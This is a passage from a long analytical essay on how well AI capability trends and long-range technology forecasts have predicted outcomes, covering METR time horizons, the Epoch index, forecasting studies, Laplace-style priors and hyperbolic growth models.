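Forecasters have recently begun extending trends in what AI can do, which are closer to Kurzweil's claims than trends in chip prices. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

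METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later revised the tasks. For largely overlapping sets of models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold at the old rate and 330-fold at the new one, so changing the tasks more than triples the forecast.

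Errors in the level of the horizon matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. At a doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts forecast dates by only about five months. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the reanalysis couldn't test whether this biases the doubling time.

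The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that puts the results of many AI tests on one scale, so it can compare models that were never given the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

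The faster trend began in September 2024, so it has a little over two years of history. In the random-walk formula, the ratio of slope error to accumulated shocks is τ/m, the forecast horizon divided by the length of the history. For a forecast of 2045, that ratio is about 8, so nearly 90% of the expected squared error would come from not knowing the slope. Companies have released dozens of models in those two years, but the estimated slope of a random walk depends only on the first and last values, so it becomes more certain only with a longer history, not with more frequent measurements.

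We don't know the shape of the curve of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on past data from four measures of AI ability, forecasting up to a year ahead. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including the index and METR's time horizon. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on those three. But several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The eight curves ranged from a steady line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, so curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can give completely different forecasts for 2045.

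The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for these conditions, though there was also little data from before reasoning models. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

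### How the 2025 extrapolations turned out

Anyone who extended these trends in 2025 can now check the forecasts against data from late 2026. The Epoch AI forecast in the table calculates the slope by Farmer and Lafond's method, using only the best scores of September 2024 (136.6) and August 2025 (150.0). The forecast of METR's trend starts from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

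| Extrapolation from August 2025 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, 14.8 points a year | 162.4 in June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Epoch index, 14.8 points a year | 168.6 in November 2026 | 174 |
| METR horizon, doubling every seven months | 16 hours in about March 2027 | METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models by May 2026 |

The index forecast was almost exact after ten months and about four months too slow after fifteen. The figure of 174 comes from Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data. Globaia gives the first GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's table has 126, so the two scales may differ slightly. A difference of that size could account for much of the four-month error.

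The same exercise a year earlier would have produced a forecast that was too low. In the summer of 2024 the best score was 130, and a rise of 6 points a year would have taken it to about 142 by June 2026. OpenAI's o1 passed that level in December 2024, because the slope changed within months. The August 2025 forecast looked so accurate because it extended the new slope.

METR's seven-month trend also proved too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting early in 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate because progress might have sped up. She soon thought even 24 hours was too low. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a warning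 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, assumed that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. Readers checked its predictions that August in the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). It predicted that models would solve 85% of the problems in a standard programming test by the end of the month, but the best had reached 75%. It also predicted that the horizon for 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, would reach four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. By early 2026 the longest measured horizon at 50% was only about five hours, so the longest at 80% was almost certainly well below four hours.

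By November 2026, the same scenario looked too slow in one respect. METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The difference matters for a forecast about the 2040s, because a single jump would bring it forward by only a few months, while a doubled rate would halve the remaining wait. A year of data is not much for distinguishing between the two.

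### Does the trend measure the right thing?

Even a perfect forecast of an index may be a poor forecast of what AI can do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170, so a straight line on the index needn't mean steady progress. Farmer and Lafond's costs at least have fixed units, such as dollars per kilowatt-hour, although a 1980 television isn't the same product as a 1950 one.

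The models at the top of the index can also do poorly at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR got similar results when it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

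Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the gap between the charts and real work is widening. In data he cites on how OpenAI's staff use AI, the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied. The data cover only four months at one company, and the result depends on which tasks people choose to hand over. But the data concern the kind of work that forecasts of human-level AI are about. If Naam is right, METR's trend could continue as expected and forecasts based on it could still put human-level AI years too early.

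## How accurate have other long-range forecasts been?

A hindcast like Farmer and Lafond's tests a formula on past prices. But both of Kurzweil's dates also depend on his judgement about what machines will do, and researchers can test judgement only by checking how old forecasts turned out. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy in 2019. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasting exercises.

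### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many past long-range forecasts, like most of Kurzweil's, were vague or lacked probabilities. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to score it found two sources with substantially different figures, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

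A score also means little without a baseline, such as the score from random guessing or from simply extending a past trend. In Tetlock's early studies of political forecasts, every question had a fixed list of answers, so a random guesser would be right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. A random-guess baseline is harder to set for a prediction that some invention will be in use by 1985, because the forecaster chose that invention from countless possibilities.

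The forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who wrote or funded even the most prominent long-range studies never went back to check them. Forecasters also rarely competed on the same questions, so their scores can't show which methods work better.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a study, Mullins (2018), from the researchers behind an earlier one with unusually open methods. Mullins registered its plan in advance and included a spreadsheet of the forecasts. Muehlhauser still found the results difficult to learn from, since careful scoring can't fix questions that were badly worded fifty years ago. The study's model of random guessing also didn't convince him.

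### From 14% to 76%

A few studies have measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts, but their results differ greatly. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews several of these studies and adds its own results.

In the earlier study with open methods, Fye and colleagues (2013) scored forecasts that gave a year for a technological event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. The margin grows with the horizon, so the drop isn't due to stricter scoring of distant dates. By this rule, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast for 2029 would succeed if a machine passed the Turing test at any time from 2020 to 2038. The window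 for his 2005 forecast for 2045 would be 2033 to 2057. However, Fye's team excluded horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% isn't direct evidence about forecasts as long-range as Kurzweil's.

Albright (2002) found better results for forecasts about computing and communications. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technologies that they expected by the end of the century. According to Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the book, Albright had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate each prediction on a five-point scale. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in other fields. Albright suggests that computing and communications technologies were already getting better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This is good evidence for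 Kurzweil's choice of subject.

Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. Forecasters had expected half of them to happen and half not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result probably reflects skill, but 18 predictions is a very small sample.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. They excluded vague statements, removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", and ended up with 81 predictions. Ten senior army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"),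 and Kott and Perconti then settled disagreements. A prediction was entirely true if such a system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use.

The average score was 0.76. Of the predictions, 81% were at least half true and 73% were more than half true. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% pointed to areas of research that had advanced and were still active. That standard is too loose to be useful here, because a technology can be promising for decades without ever working.

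| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technological events | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technological events | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios in mental health care | 30 years | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
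| Albright | 100 technologies | 33 years | Ratings by eight experts | About 80% in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 years | Working system by 2020 | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from different tests of success. Suppose a forecaster said in 1995 that armies would have guided mortar rounds by 2020, and the first ones arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success. Fye's team would count it as a failure, because the rounds came 15 years early and their rule allows seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also accepted a working prototype, while Fye's team looked at whether people had adopted the technology. This second difference matters for forecasts like Kurzweil's for 2019, many of which failed because people didn't use devices that already existed. Partial credit made little difference,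 since 71 of the 81 final scores were either 0 or 1.

The military forecasts had another advantage, because one source was a US Army project on its own future, and an army can help make such predictions come true by paying for the equipment. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, so a forecaster could get a perfect score while missing a decisive weapon. Their result is decent evidence that well-informed people can list many of the technologies that will exist in 25 years, but much weaker evidence that they can predict when each one will arrive.

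As in Albright's study, predictions about information technology did better. Those about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The worst category, weapons aimed at targets in plain view, scored 0.50, but it could not have scored very high because its nine predictions included two contradictory pairs, in which one author expected a laser or electromagnetic gun and another expected none.

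### Novelists and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurate past predictions resembling today's predictions about AI had been. For *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they had thought a lot about the future but clearly weren't famous just for having been right about it. This avoids the common mistake of studying people known for correct predictions, which makes forecasters look more accurate than they are.

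Karnofsky concluded that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either", with Clarke and Asimov doing about equally well. But he had no clear benchmark for "fine", and readers disputed some of the scores. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and the scorers marked this wrong. One reader objected in the discussion of Karnofsky's article that such decisions leave a lot of room for debate. The first person went into orbit in 1961, so the prediction failed only if "space travel" means more than that, such as ordinary people buying tickets.

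The programmer and blogger Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion. In *Futurist predictions*, he took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their results. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3% and found the trend-watcher John Naisbitt too vague to score. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* summarizes Luu as arguing that futurists' overall record is quite bad, and that this counts against present attempts to plan for the distant future. A reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, disputes his criticism of Karnofsky and notes that the two judge track records quite differently.

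Luu and Karnofsky scored different people by different standards, so both could be right about their own samples. A list of well-known futurists may favour people who make exciting claims, which fail more often. Neither set of scores has a baseline.

### Twenty-five years of nuclear and border forecasts

Muehlhauser pressed Tetlock to publish a study that does include baselines. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that political experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022.

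Thirteen people took part in the study in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The study compares specialists on each subject with generalists, who were also highly educated. Conditions were poor because the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to choose probabilities in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

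The researchers used AUC, short for "area under the curve", to measure how well the forecasts distinguished future nuclear powers from other countries. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went nuclear gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

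Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that specialists' scores for forecasts about nuclear weapons hardly declined, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Border changes were harder to forecast, with scores falling from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25, and specialists had no real advantage.

These numbers are much higher than Fye's 14%, but the researchers deliberately chose questions on which forecasters had a chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea qualified as new nuclear powers, so someone who answered "no change" to every 25-year question would have been right 88% of the time. Some candidates, such as Sweden, were also easy to rule out.

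Easy cases raise the AUC directly. If a share q of the countries that stayed non-nuclear are so unlikely that everyone ranks them correctly, and the forecaster scores x on the rest, then

AUC = q + (1 − q)x

If q is 0.7, the generalists' 0.89 corresponds to only 0.63 on the harder cases, not far above guessing, while the specialists' 0.97 corresponds to 0.90. The true q is unknown, but slow change can clearly make modest skill look excellent, though it doesn't easily explain the specialists' result.

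Another measure, the Brier score, takes the size of the probabilities into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For nuclear weapons at 25 years, specialists scored 0.05 and generalists 0.08. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12% of the answers would be "yes", and said 12% every time, would have scored 0.10. For borders, both groups scored 0.15, and the equivalent baseline was 0.17. Tetlock and colleagues therefore found skill on both subjects, though not much on borders.

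The journal published replies from three political scientists. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggested that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is technical, and outsiders underestimate how hard it is to build a bomb. Daniel Treisman attributed the difference to how regular the causes are. He argued that expertise helps most when causes are moderately regular, since everyone predicts well when they are very regular and nobody does when they are very irregular. He added that long forecasts can be easier than short ones, as with the effect of economic development on democracy. Etel Solingen thought generalists expected any threatened country with enough money and technology to want a bomb, and overlooked what held countries back.

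In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues tested Solingen's idea on the individual forecasts. On average, generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance within 25 years, and specialists gave it 6%. The figures were 10% and 5% for Japan, and 7% and 1% for Taiwan. The idea fits Germany and Iran less well, because specialists gave them slightly higher chances than generalists did. Specialists gave Iran 52%, and the researchers concede that expertise would have been worth almost nothing if every case had been as hard as Iran.

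The same forecasts show how much averaging helps. On average, the generalists put the chance at 54% for India, 52% for North Korea and 51% for Pakistan, against 49% for Iraq and 46% for Iran. On these averages, the three real cases ranked narrowly above every other country the researchers list separately, while individual generalists made many more mistakes.

Poast also argued that good forecasts should be conditional. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concluded that the forecast was quite accurate. It would be fairer to call it untested, because NATO never dissolved. A conditional forecast can be more useful than an unconditional one, but it can be scored only when its condition is met.

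All these results also depend on how history happened to turn out. Specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years of 1997, and generalists gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but a single war would have reversed the ranking. With that caveat, the study weakens Tetlock's earlier view that political forecasters can predict only the obvious ten years ahead.

### Sixty years of predicting AI

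Predictions of human-level AI offer none of these advantages. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions from 1950 onwards, reducing each to a single year. Predicted dates fifty years apart were common. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data didn't support the popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them.

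Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 non-expert predictions. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones.

That conclusion was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. They thought it recorded whether an expert had made each prediction, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority, so people such as Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers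 and 13% for everyone else. Predictions appear to differ by occupation, but this may only be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that their predictions disagree widely and that many had already failed. Psychologists have also found that people become good at a task when they get quick feedback, which people predicting AI decades ahead never get.

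The disagreement among the predictions is the best of these arguments, because predictions fifty years apart can't all be nearly right. The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Fifteen had failed by 2012, but no machine of this kind existed then, so every prediction for an earlier date had to be wrong. Predictions for later dates could still be right.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs a new idea. They thought people could forecast the first kind fairly well, with Moore's law as the extreme case. As an example of the second kind, they asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, and suggested that a proof was unlikely to come soon because the problem was so old. Mathematicians using AI found a proof in November 2026, fourteen years after the paper. Kurzweil treats human-level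 AI mainly as the first kind of progress, but predictions based on computing power often don't include an argument that no new idea is needed.

### The tournament of 2022

Recent forecasters have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to forecast risks to humanity and related trends. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

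Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three outcomes are scores on standard tests of language models.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
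| MMLU, questions across many school and professional subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000, but because they weren't, it is fairer to treat the results as one large surprise than as four. The forecasters also finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

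The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the extended trend either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow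 trends, which suit such rules.

These forecasts looked at most three years ahead, so they aren't long-range. The institute had hoped to use them to learn whose long-range views to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with what people believed about risks by 2100. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

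### Which forecasts tend to come true?

Forecasts about computing have done better than those about most other technologies, in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's. Part of the reason may be that computing advances fast. If progress is quicker than a forecaster expects, anything she predicted "by 2000" arrives early and counts as a success. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters had to predict how high the scores would be, so faster progress than they expected made their forecasts wrong. People may therefore be good at predicting what will become possible in computing, but not especially good at predicting when.

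Forecasts also tend to be more accurate when the quantity changes slowly, but that accuracy overstates the forecaster's skill. Muehlhauser lists a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was only about 3% too high. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the predicted rise of 53 was about a quarter larger than the actual rise of 42. An error of that size in the growth would ruin a forecast of a quantity that doubles every year or two.

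Forecasting is also easier when a quantity has been measured for a long time, because the forecaster has a trend to extend. The price of hydrogen and scores on AI tests are measurable too, but in 2022 people had little history from which to judge how fast either would change.

None of these studies can separate the effects of subject, speed and measurement, because no one assigned forecasters to questions at random. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists have been much better than the educated opinion of their day at seeing what technology would make possible, but often too optimistic about dates and no better than anyone else at foreseeing the social consequences. The studies' results fit that impression. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 will be correct only if he is right about the technology, the date and the social consequences.

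## How have forecasters put bounds on the date of a transformation?

Several researchers have estimated the probability of human-level AI, or of the economic upheaval it might bring, over a range of dates, rather than naming a single year as Kurzweil does. They started from quite different evidence: the long failure to build human-level AI, the growth of the world economy, the computation brains perform, and the opinions of people who follow the field. Their estimates for the next ten years or so range from a few per cent to more than 50 per cent.

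### Seventy years of failure

Suppose you knew only that researchers had been trying to build a human-level machine since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and that they had failed every year. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of ignorance. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

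1/(n + 2)

After 70 failed years, the chance for the next year is therefore 1/72. The chance of failing for another m years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything in between cancels. The chance of at least one success is what remains, m/(n + m + 1). For the 19 years to the end of 2045 this gives 19/90, or about 21%. For the three years to the end of 2029 it gives 3/74, or 4%.

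The rule behind these numbers is flawed, even though the numbers look reasonable. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy, points out that anyone who applied it in 1956 would have put the chance of success at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the length of each trial. Two-year trials lower the chance for the first decade to 83%, and one-month trials raise it to 99%.

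It matters even more whether a trial is a year or a unit of work. Suppose each trial is one researcher working for one year, and research effort grows by 11% a year, roughly the growth in AI papers that Davidson uses. The total work since 1956 will then be 7.3 times as large by 2045 as it is now. With so many trials, Laplace's rule comes down to

1 − (work so far)/(work by 2045) = 1 − 1/7.3 = 86%

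The same assumption of ignorance now gives 86% instead of 21%. Counted this way, the chance of success is 50% each time the total doubles, which takes 6.6 years. But a forecaster who had used the rule in 1980, with the same growth, would have given less than a 1% chance that AI would still fall short in 2026.

A reader's comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* gets a similar result by counting people who are interested in the date of AI. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, most of them live near the arrival date, and half live within one doubling time of it. This argument has the same weakness, since people in every earlier decade of growth could have used it too.

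Davidson's repair is to replace the 50% for the first trial with something more sensible. If the chance for the first year is 1/N, then after n failures the yearly chance is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. A first-year chance of 1/N also means even odds of success within N − 1 years, which makes the choice of N easier to think about. The table applies the formula to the 19 years to 2045, after 70 years without success.

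| Chance for the first year | Date by which success had even odds, seen from 1956 | Chance by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 21% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 10% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 4.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 1.7% |

Davidson prefers values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He defines AGI as software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, and he got his values by comparing it with other kinds of project. One comparison was with ambitious technologies that a whole scientific field had set out to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak and thinks people could reasonably choose values that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

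He also tried counting inputs other than years. For research effort, he treated each 1% increase in the total as a trial, because ideas get harder to find and one more researcher adds less to a large field than to a small one. AI research has grown faster than research in general, so this count raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computation used to train the largest AI system raised it to 15%, because that computation has grown even faster. He combined the three counts, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

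A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson can answer part of this objection by choosing the first-trial chance so that, say, the first twenty years have a 10% chance in total. It then hardly matters whether a trial is a month or a year. But the 10% still needs a justification, and it largely determines the result. Seventy years of failure lower a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/370, so anyone who concludes from these failures that AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must already have thought so before the first one.

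Davidson meant his 8% only as a starting point, and it leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. He imagines a forecaster isolated since 1956 who learns each year only about budgets and that AGI hasn't arrived. In 2021, Davidson thought the missing evidence would lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, with AI proving famous theorems, it would raise them.

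### Growth that reaches infinity

Other forecasters look at the economy, which has grown faster as it has got bigger. If Y is the size of the economy, a simple equation for this is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, so Y never becomes infinite. If b is above zero, the rate rises with size. Writing g for today's growth rate, the solution is

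Y = Y₀ (1 − bgt)^(−1/b)

The bracket reaches zero, and Y becomes infinite, at t = 1/(bg). With growth of 3% a year, this happens in 33 years if b is 1, in 67 years if b is 0.5, and in 333 years if b is 0.1. The date therefore depends heavily on b, which forecasters have to estimate mostly from rough figures for the ancient and medieval world.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They found that b was very close to 1. In their fitted equation, population became infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they named Friday, 13 November as the day. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time (1960) reported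 that von Foerster did not believe population would become infinite.

The curve nevertheless matched the population well for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of schedule. But the equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, and the rate had peaked a quarter of a century earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since halved. The growth rate could therefore have shown that the forecast was failing long before the population total did. Yakovenko's version of the curve, which he fitted to data from 1700 to 2000, put the 2023 population at nearly 40 billion, compared with an actual 8.06 billion.

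Yakovenko also found that a slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130, fits the period from 10,000 BCE to 1700. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect records would have missed the date that later data implied by 1,100 years, because the Industrial Revolution changed the slope. He now expects population to peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. He gets that year by bending the faster curve over at the point where it would have become infinite, so the date depends as much on the shape he chose as on recent births and deaths.

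In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) applied the idea to the world's total economic output since 10,000 BCE, which he thought was a better measure of people's capacity to innovate than population. He added randomness, so that each simulated history has its own setbacks and lucky breaks. In one simulation the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output only a possibility, but his model makes it practically certain.

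This result follows from ordinary economics if investment also improves technology. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology that produces one unit of output. If investment doubles everything except technology, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Investing that output adds four units to each input, which raises each from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. The next round raises output to 1,764. The economist Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich a society is. Roodman finds that implausible, since richer societies spend more on research.

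Roodman's date of 2047 is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement is weak evidence for either date. Roodman's 95% range of 16 years either way describes uncertainty about the median, and he says it leaves out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. His own tests give reasons to doubt that it does. Nineteenth-century growth was much faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted.

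Output has recently grown much more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. The curve multiplies output by about 61 each time the years left until 2047 shrink tenfold, which corresponds to a b of about 0.56. In 2019, with 28 years left, output should have been growing by 1/(0.56 × 28), or 6.4% a year. It had actually doubled since 2000, which is about 3.65% a year. If growth accelerated from that rate, the formula would have output reach infinity in about 2068.

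Roodman takes the infinity in his model as a sign that something the model neglects, such as the time people need to adopt an invention, will eventually matter, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could explode or collapse, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. This reading is sensible, but it doesn't provide a date for the transformation.

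### Anchors from biology

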